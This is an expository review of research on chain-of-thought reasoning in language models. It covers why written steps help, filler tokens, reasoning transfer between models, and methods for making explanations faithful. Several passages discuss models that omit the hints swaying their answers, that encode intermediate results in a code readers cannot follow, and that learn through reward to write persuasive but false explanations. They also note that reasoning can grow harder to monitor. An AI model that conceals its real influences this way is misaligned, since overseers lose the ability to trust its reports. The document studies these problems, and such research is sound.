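Current language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text, called a token, through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed.

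Suppose a counter starts at 4 and the instructions are to add 3, double, subtract 5, triple and add 2. If the model writes down the result of each update, it writes 7, 14, 9, 27 and 29. If it has to answer immediately, it must get from 4 to 29 in one pass through its layers. To simplify, suppose the network has 12 layers and each update takes three. Without writing anything down, the model reaches 27 at the last layer and has none left to add 2. If it has written down 27, that number is part of its input on the next pass, so it needs only three layers to add 2. It could handle fifty updates in the same way.

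Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe this as a process that stores its state in text. If Sₖ is the text so far, M the model and ⊕ means "followed by", then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

The model can be compared to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The person would write down whatever they need for the next ten seconds, which need not include how they worked it out.

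Extra tokens also help because the model does computation at every token, even if the token is only a dot. It can do some of the five updates in parallel. One position could work out that 4 plus 3 is 7, another that "double, subtract 5" turns x into 2x − 5, and a third that "triple, add 2" turns x into 3x + 2. Combining the first two gives 9, and applying the third gives 29, so the work takes three rounds instead of five. But dots don't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence, because they don't carry results from the last layer back to the first.

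*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises a counterpart to this difference in complexity theory. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems. Adding meaningless tokens keeps it within that class, as long as their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A long enough chain of thought lets it solve problems outside the class. Under a standard assumption, one such problem is working out where several cups end up after an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

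### Where written steps help

If this account is right, steps should help most on problems with many intermediate results, and the early evidence fits. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared worked examples with and without explanations for four models, on two kinds of reading question and e-SNLI. On a synthetic reading task that required connecting two facts, explaining before answering lowered OPT's accuracy from 40.5% to 29.6% but raised InstructGPT's from 54.8% to 58.5%. Only the newest model, text-davinci-002, improved clearly on all three tasks, rising from 72.0% to 86.9% on the synthetic one.

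The explanations were often wrong. When InstructGPT gave its explanation before its answer on the synthetic task, 73% of its explanations agreed with the passage and 65% led to the answer it gave. False explanations were still useful as warnings, because an explanation that misstated the passage usually came with a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett trained a program to estimate how reliable each explanation was, and used it to improve accuracy on all three tasks.

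Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it. In their own tests, up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

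They also separated planning from execution by having models first write each problem as a program or logical formulas. Answering directly from this plan usually didn't give good results. The models did better when they worked through the plan in writing, and better still when an ordinary program or solver ran it. This supports the idea that the written text mainly keeps track of intermediate results.

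These studies tested prompting. For models trained to reason at length, the conclusion holds only in part. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, on which more reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry and formal logic and did little for simple factual questions. But later results on facts differ:

- In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. The questions needed only one fact each, such as where Oasis played their first show.
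- *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went only from 23.0% to 25.9%.

Some of GPT-5's gain on SimpleQA may come from answering more often. It gave a right or wrong answer to 44.6% of the questions without thinking and 56.3% with thinking, and presumably declined the rest. But among the questions it answered, the share it got right also rose, from about 45% to 74%.

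Thinking also fails to help on some symbolic tasks. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters of a text, Gemma 4 31B did equally well with and without thinking on four tasks where it was almost perfect, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when given one worked example. On questions about what people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on one benchmark but did worse in every comparison on another.

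Intermediate steps help with more than mathematics and symbolic reasoning, though even there a model gains nothing from writing out what it can already do at once. The gains in recalling facts are harder to explain, since a question about one fact has no intermediate results to store. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) considers two explanations. The extra tokens may give the model more computation regardless of their content, or writing down related facts may help it recall the right one. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, concurrent work found evidence for both.

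### What a row of dots can do

Researchers have tested the first explanation with filler tokens, such as dots. Dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, but Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use them. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because both columns add up to 10, which leaves 0 once the carry is dropped.

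With lists of 12 numbers, the model was right 100% of the time after a row of dots. A model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many rounds. But the first model had trained on a mixture of dots and written solutions whose steps could be done in any order. Training on dots alone didn't work, and neither did using solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Most human reasoning has steps that depend on earlier ones, so although the experiment showed that transformers can learn to benefit from dots, it gave little reason to expect this of ordinary language models.

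Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed filler between the question and the answer and showed the models five examples that also contained filler, without changing the models' weights.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
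| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 35% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. The benefit varied by model. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

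To find out what happens over the dots, the researchers translated the model's internal activity at each position into the tokens it favoured. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

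They also copied the internal activity over the dots from one question into another. On the task with one recalled number, the model gave the other question's answer only 13% of the time. But that answer also rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the activity over the dots evidently affects the answer.

Dots are the clearest case of steps that help without explaining anything, because a reader learns nothing from them. But ordinary written steps may not work the same way. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on the systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On this task, at least, the numbers in the text were the ones the model was computing at the time.

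### Training on the wrong traces

Text can also look like reasoning but have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on 30-by-30 grids. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they had no prior training on ordinary language. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze cell by cell.

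Some models trained on paths alone and some on the correct traces. A third group trained on shuffled traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows how often the models found a legal path to the goal.

| Trained on | Tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | The same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
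| Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Mazes without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | The same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces wrote traces that were never valid for the maze they were given, yet they mostly did as well as the others or better. Reinforcement learning then raised the first of these models from 83.3% to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct traces. Fine-tuning an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, gave broadly similar results.

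The experiment shows that a trace can help even if it is about a different problem, but not that any text would help. A search through another maze contains information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours and how the distance to a goal changes. The models without traces also learned from far less text per maze, which could partly explain their poor performance. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled a small share of the traces, then recovered when they shuffled a larger share. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness.

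They also argue that correct traces and correct paths are only loosely connected, because models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. But for the model trained on mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct paths followed a valid trace, and a single error made a trace invalid. The connection was much weaker on problems harder than those in training, where the share fell to 51.8%.

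The results show that a model's success is not enough to infer that its steps are relevant. But none of these models learned to reason from human language, so the results are not evidence that the steps of a large reasoning model are usually irrelevant.

### Passing the steps to another model

Experiments that pass a chain of thought from one model to another suggest that the source and content of the steps both matter. Neither would matter much if steps helped only by giving a model more time to compute.

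Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave the reasoning of three stronger models to four weaker ones. The weaker models solved 16% to 46% of competition mathematics problems on their own. With a complete chain of thought from a stronger model, they came within 0.17 percentage points of that model's accuracy on average.

A weaker model could achieve this by copying the answer from the end of the chain, so the researchers cut each chain into ten parts and revealed them one after another. Depending on the condition, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

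On the mathematics problems, copying explains most of the weaker model's success when it could not continue the reasoning. In that condition, 94.5% of its first correct answers came after the chain had already stated the answer. When the model could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the answer appeared. The check counted the right number anywhere in the chain as the answer, so it may have included some coincidences. That would make the first figure too high and the second too low.

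Incomplete reasoning is therefore useful because of its content. Researchers examined 494 cases in which a weaker model failed alone but succeeded when given part of a chain of reasoning that didn't yet contain the answer. About half of these partial chains supplied an approach, such as a way of dividing the problem into cases, and nearly all the others supplied intermediate results. A language model classified the partial chains, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 classifications they checked.

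The content of intermediate steps can lower a model's accuracy as well as raise it. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had five models calculate clinical values from patients' notes, after another model had removed any stated answers from the chains of reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 14% of the time with its own reasoning and 34% with reasoning from QwQ-32B. DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 41% with its own reasoning to 25% with a weaker model's.

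Sharing a chain of reasoning raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. No shared chain brought the models' average accuracy above 40%, so at least 26% of the comparisons must have been agreements on a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement produced by one small model's reasoning from 11% to 39%, but the accuracy of the models that read it stayed at about 30%.

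*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) also tested whether corrupted reasoning makes a model abandon a correct answer. Whether the corrupted reasoning did harm depended most on which model wrote it, while the benefit of sound reasoning depended more on which model received it.

Other models can evidently use the content of a chain of thought, but this doesn't show that the model that wrote it relied on the same content. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating successful transfer as evidence of faithfulness.

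### Text and graphs at equal cost

If written steps help by storing results, a graph might store them better than text, because it shows which result depends on which. But a model usually writes more when it builds a tree or a graph, and extra tokens alone can help, so a fair comparison has to give both formats the same amount of computation. Sprague and colleagues make the same point about comparing a chain of thought with a direct answer.

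Many studies report tokens per correct answer. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) found that ordinary chains of thought needed fewer than trees or graphs, with 547 on GSM8K and 1,781 on HotpotQA. This measure favours methods that use few tokens. Suppose reasoning in text takes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while reasoning with a graph takes 1,000 and is right 90% of the time. Text uses 625 tokens per correct answer and the graph about 1,111, but the graph may still be the better way to use 1,000 tokens. To find out, one would have to let the model use all 1,000 tokens for text, perhaps by checking its answer or trying again.

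*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) takes computing budget into account when comparing reasoning methods. It compares tree-of-thoughts, in which a model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the best, with writing several separate chains of reasoning and choosing the most common answer. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the tree's success depended heavily on the ratings. Accuracy fell significantly when the model rated each step once instead of three times. Part of the tree's advantage therefore came from using more computation to get good ratings, rather than from the structure of the reasoning.

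Giving two methods the same token limit may not make the comparison fair either. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) compared two ways of searching a tree. One merged similar branches and used about 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. The other became more accurate with extra tokens, but only after it had used the tokens it needed to get started. Which method looks better can therefore depend on the limit the researchers choose.

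The best recent evidence for graphs comes from *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in graphs that a program can execute. In almost every setting, these models wrote less than models trained to reason in free text, with equal or better accuracy according to the paper. But the free-text models earned rewards only for correct answers and the right format, so a reward for brevity might have shortened their text too.

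*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) represents a problem as a graph of calculations. A chain of thought works through the graph one node at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the whole graph. A model that repeats its internal computation without writing can process all the nodes in a layer together. A language model that writes out a graph still writes it one node at a time, so changing the format alone doesn't give it this advantage.

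### From "it improves the answer" to "it explains the answer"

People who trust a chain of thought because it makes a model more accurate rely on an argument like this:

1. The model answers more accurately when it writes steps first.
2. So the steps helped to produce this answer.
3. They helped through what they say to a human reader.
4. What they say includes everything important that produced the answer.
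5. So the steps explain the answer.

Intermediate steps often improve a model's accuracy, but that is an average over many questions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the steps may have made no difference to three quarters of the correct answers. To find out whether a particular answer depended on its steps, one has to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

The third claim doesn't follow from the second, as the dots and the shuffled traces show. Levy and colleagues add that a model could give words meanings of its own. In the counter example, it could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The record would then be 17, 24, 19, 37 and 39. A human reader would take every number to be wrong, but the model would still reach 29. They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones.

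Such a code is possible, but models may not use one. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording a chain of thought barely affected accuracy, and models can continue a chain that another model wrote. The third claim is therefore often reasonable for ordinary chains of thought, but it needs its own evidence.

The fourth claim is the weakest. A model that could do two updates at a time might write only 14, 27 and 29. Each number would be correct and necessary, but the record would omit two of the five results. Even the full record leaves out how the model obtained each result. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 showed that this need not be the method taught in school.

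When a model can't solve a problem at once, its chain of thought is probably a true record of an intermediate result if changing that result in the text changes the answer accordingly, and if the result appears in the model's internal activity just before the model writes it. That may be enough to find the step at which a calculation went wrong, but explaining why the model chose that calculation requires evidence from outside the chain.

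## Training and designing for more faithful explanations

Developers can try to make explanations more faithful by designing the system so that the answer has to follow from the written steps, or by training the model to explain its answers more accurately. The first approach can guarantee that the steps affect the answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at those steps. Training could in principle improve any explanation, but so far the gains are often small or limited to the kind of question used in training.

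### Running the explanation as a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) give an example of an answer that has nothing to do with the steps before it. A man owns 13 Lego sets and sells some of them for $15 each. He buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. Asked how many sets he still has, a model calculated that he must have had $200 and then answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in its calculation. (He has 2.)

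Their remedy is to let a separate program work out the answer. Take their question of whether an apple would sink in water:

1. The language model splits the question into two smaller ones, about the density of an apple and the density of water. It answers them from memory with 0.75 and 1 gram per cubic centimetre.
2. It writes both densities as facts in Datalog, a logic programming language, and adds the rule that the answer is "yes" only if the apple is denser than water.
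3. A Datalog interpreter runs the program. Since 0.75 is less than 1, the answer is "no".

The language model never produces the answer itself. Changing 0.75 to 1.2 in the program must change the answer to "yes", so the answer is guaranteed to depend causally on the program.

With Codex, a language model for programming, Lyu and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on 9 of the 10 sets of questions they chose. The relative gains were 6.3% on mathematical word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that need several facts and 21.4% on family relationships. A relative gain of 6.3% would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to about 74%.

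The program does not show why the model wrote 0.75. Suppose the question had included a professor's opinion that apples sink, and this had led the model to write 1.2. The interpreter would output "yes", and the program would correctly show how the interpreter reached that answer, but it would not mention the professor. Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim to make this translation stage interpretable. The program also contains comments in ordinary language, and nothing in their main experiments forces the comments to match the code. A reader who cannot program might see 0.75 in a comment while the interpreter uses 1.2.

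*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly. This condition mixes faithfulness with correct formulation, since an incorrect program is still an accurate record of what the solver did, even though it answers a different question from the one the user asked.

One remedy for faulty translations is to translate the question several times and take the most common answer (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). Another is to relax the logical constraints when a translation is faulty or the question has no unique answer (*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, 2026). Both remedies weaken the guarantee a little. No single program accounts for an answer chosen by vote, and if the system relaxes constraints, the reader also needs to know which ones.

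### Answering the parts in isolation

Many questions do not translate well into code. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, keep everything in ordinary language but control what the model can see at each step. In their method, called factored decomposition, the apple question would go like this:

1. The model reads the question and lists smaller questions. It might ask for the density of an apple, for the density of water, and whether the one number is larger than the other.
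2. It answers the two questions about density in separate sessions, without seeing the original question.
3. It puts the results into the remaining question, which becomes "Is 0.75 larger than 1?", and answers that in a new session as well.
4. It reads the original question again, together with all the smaller questions and their answers, and chooses the final answer.

If the question contains the professor's opinion, the session that looks up the density of an apple never sees it.

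To test whether answering the smaller questions in isolation matters, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also had the model write the questions and answers in one continuous text. They used four sets of questions, and their model was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and trained with human feedback to be helpful.

| | Chain of thought | Smaller questions in one text | Smaller questions in isolation |
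|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the steps short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to an inserted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Splitting the question was enough to make the answers depend much more on the content of the steps. But it did not protect against bias, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, which lowered accuracy more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Only isolation reduced the effect of bias. Accuracy with isolation was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought. Prompting with examples that contained no reasoning gave 79.7% accuracy, so isolation kept about a third of the chain of thought's improvement over that baseline.

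Isolation keeps the professor's opinion from affecting most of the steps, so the model has less bias to report. Its lower sensitivity to bias therefore does not mean that it reports its biases better. The opinion can still affect the first and last steps. The model has read it when it chooses the smaller questions, so it might ask how much sugar an apple contains instead of how dense it is. It reads the opinion again at the last step, where it can ignore the answers it has collected.

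### Training answers to depend on the steps

FRODO, from *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), trains a similar dependence into the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes FRODO as having two parts. One part writes the reasoning. It learns from pairs of reasoning chains, one valid and one deliberately wrong or irrelevant, to prefer the valid one. For the glass on the pillow, it would learn to prefer "a pillow is soft" to "a pillow is hard". The other part chooses the answer, and its training objective makes the answer depend on the reasoning.

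FRIT, a 2025 method by Swaroop and colleagues, alters individual steps in a model's chain of reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It then trains the model towards chains whose steps affect the answer.

Both methods are designed to produce causal dependence, but neither requires the model to reveal an influence it left out. A preference for valid reasoning could even discourage the model from revealing one. If the model labels the pillow "weakens" because the user said so, FRODO's training still favours the valid argument about softness over a remark about the user.

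### Training on the word that mattered

To train a model to report its own reasons, one needs examples of true reports, which nobody has. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, construct approximations of one word each. They hide one word of the input at a time and measure how far the probability of the model's prediction falls. If ŷ is the prediction, x the input and x₋w the input with the word w hidden, the influence of w is

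I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₋w).

In the sentence "I hate waking up early", "hate" would be the word that most influences the verdict "negative". The researchers built three kinds of explanation from this word. The model had to name "hate", rewrite the sentence with "hate" blacked out, or change the sentence to "I love waking up early" to reverse the verdict. They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 50,000 such explanations at a time.

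An explanation passes the test if the model's prediction changes once somebody edits the input accordingly. The table shows how often the larger model's explanations passed before and after training on the same task:

| Explanation | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the word | 14.0% to 25.5% | 17.7% to 29.9% | 18.5% to 28.1% |
| Blacks it out | 11.0% to 20.4% | 31.7% to 30.6% | 14.9% to 26.5% |
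| Reverses the verdict | 30.3% to 59.5% | 24.3% to 19.2% | 4.9% to 41.7% |

The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases across both models. Most rates were still low, partly because removing a single word often doesn't change a prediction. In a check on sentiment, only 30% to 44% of the constructed explanations passed.

Gains carried over reliably to untrained tasks only when the model had to name important words. After training on sentiment, the pass rate rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Training also carried over between kinds of explanation, at least on sentiment, where a model trained only to name the important word became better at blacking it out and at reversing the verdict.

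Accuracy fell sharply in some of Doi and colleagues' results, although they report no significant loss. When the larger model learned to name words for news topics, its accuracy on that task fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. This also makes the gain in faithfulness harder to interpret, because a model that has become unsure of its predictions may change them more easily when a word is removed. Its explanations would then pass the faithfulness test more often without being any better.

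### Rewarding mentions of real influences

Cheah and colleagues train models to give fuller explanations in free text. They insert a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and check whether the model's answer differs from its answer to the original question. The model then explains its answer. It earns a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't. Otherwise the reward is 0.

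In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that he wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" to the scenario changes the answer to that he wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy.

They measure success by the correlation between influence and mention. Let a be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention and b the number they omit. Let c be the number of insertions without influence that they mention and d the number they omit. Then

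φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose 100 insertions had an influence and 100 had none. If the explanations mention 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, the correlation is about 0.70. If they mentioned nearly all the insertions, or almost none, it would be close to 0.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 6,000 examples from e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The table gives the correlations on unused questions from these two sources and on two question sets not used in training.

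| Model | Training | Words, same sources | Words, new sources | Opinions, same sources | Opinions, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | Words | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinions | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | None | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 | Words | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 | Opinions | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

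Training on opinions carried over to new questions, very strongly in Qwen3, but training on inserted words hardly did. Training on one kind of insertion also did little for the other. Cheah and colleagues emphasize one exception, Llama's 0.18, as a sign that the model had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. They write that this model was trained on words and tested on opinions, but their table shows the reverse.

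A simple shortcut could explain why opinions are easier. The model has already answered when it writes its explanation, so it could mention the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's opinion. This would usually be right because the inserted opinions name an incorrect answer. The disclosure would be useful to an auditor, but the model wouldn't need to know what had influenced it. Researchers could test this by inserting opinions that match the answer the model gave without them. A model that uses the shortcut would mention those too.

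The reward also counts any mention of the word that influenced the answer, regardless of how the explanation uses it. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the nonsensical word "tutorially" makes a model answer that Remy wants to make sure the directions are accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would not worry about making them accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earns the full reward even though it contradicts the model's answer and doesn't attribute that answer to the word.

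The researchers acknowledge further limits. Before training, they labelled insertions as influential or not, and they did not update these labels as the model changed, so part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure accuracy. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, which avoids false mentions but gives readers less context.

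Another experiment suggests that recognising an influence and reporting it are separate skills. The researchers trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen3, the correlation between these responses and the truth reached 0.55 for inserted words and 0.59 for inserted opinions. But when these models explained an answer in free text, they still failed to mention the influences.

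### Whether gains show up on other measures

If training makes explanations more faithful, they should also improve on measures not used in the training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one faithfulness measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and tested it on the other measures.

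Most of these measures, which the researchers call contextual, change the text of the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with dots. The parametric measure removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's parameters.

Training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual measure improved the parametric score in 40 of 48. Among the four measures that change the text, however, training on one improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons, and about half would improve by chance alone. The average gains were also small, 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preferences, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

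Improving a model on one of these measures can make it worse on another. Training models to react to inserted mistakes made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model can score higher on the inserted-mistakes test by changing its answer whenever the text changes, which would lower its score on the rewording test. Ideally, a model would react to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording.

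Combining two trained models produced much larger gains. In Llama 3.1, the score for cutting the chain short rose from 0.12 to 0.38, and the score for replacing it with dots rose from 0.15 to 0.38. These scores measure how much probability the original answer loses when part or all of the chain is missing, so they would also rise if the model had become worse at answering without a chain. Measuring its accuracy without one would show whether this happened.

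Accuracy with the chain rose by 6 to 8 points on elementary science questions and stayed about the same on logic questions. Sun and colleagues examined the chains that had changed most and found that many gains came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. This greater consistency does not necessarily mean that the text reports more of what influenced the answer.

The results partly support *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), an earlier and more pessimistic paper. Young cites research showing that faithful chains of thought are inherently hard to achieve and verify. Training can evidently raise particular scores, but faithfulness remains difficult to verify.

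### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning to train on. They can show a model the question and answer and have it write the reasoning. The result is a post-hoc explanation that looks like a chain of thought, but a model trained on it will later have to reason without seeing the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how much such reasoning depends on the answer. Their simplest measure counts the distinctive words that the reasoning shares with the answer. Another compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view. If H is this uncertainty, Q the question, A the answer and R the reasoning so far, the measure is the average over all tokens of

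H(next token | Q, R) − H(next token | Q, A, R).

A large difference means that the answer guided the writing, even if none of the answer's words appear in it. The last measure is how much easier the finished reasoning makes it to predict the answer.

An obvious precaution is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model first writes a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then fills it in. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer:

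| Instruction | Shared words | Guidance during writing | Answer predictable from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the text look slightly more independent of the answer, but the answer influenced the writing more. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then cannot stop thinking of it. The model would have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The researchers measured the stronger influence but did not test this explanation.

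Peng and colleagues also trained models on the different kinds of reasoning. Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. It solved 33.3% after training on plain backward reasoning, 35.0% when the writer had hidden the answer, and 44.2% with a refined version of the skeleton method. They attribute part of the loss to a lack of comparable mathematics in the training data, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the overall drop. The study did not test whether the trained models' own explanations are faithful.

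### Rewarding explanations for looking good

A grader who only reads an explanation can judge whether it is clear, sensible and convincing, but needs to know what influenced the answer to judge whether it is true. Cheah and colleagues get this information by comparing the answers with and without an insertion. Without such a comparison, the grader will reward a convincing false explanation as much as an equally convincing true one.

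A false explanation will often get a higher reward than a true one. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint in 100 answers and admits it in 40 of the explanations. The grader gives higher scores to explanations that argue from the facts, so each round of training makes explanations like the other 60 more common. Eventually the model may never mention the professor, although the hint still sways it as often as before. A missing mention was weak evidence before training that the hint had played no part, but afterward it is no evidence. Training can remove admissions of doubt, guessing or mistakes in the same way.

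Cheah and colleagues raise this objection to MARIO, a 2023 training method that rewards a model if a separate judge can predict the correct answer from the explanation. They argue that this reward favours persuasive arguments and may suppress the disclosure of biases. The experiment with hidden answers is a related warning, because the text there also looked more independent of the answer while depending on it more. But that experiment changed the instructions and did not reward appearance, so it is only indirect evidence of what such rewards do.

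Developers can avoid directly rewarding reasoning for its appearance by hiding it from the graders. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It also stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so hiding the text from graders is evidently not enough to keep it readable. Rewarding only correct answers favours whatever text leads to them, and that text need not make sense to a reader, as experiments with models trained on shuffled maze traces showed.
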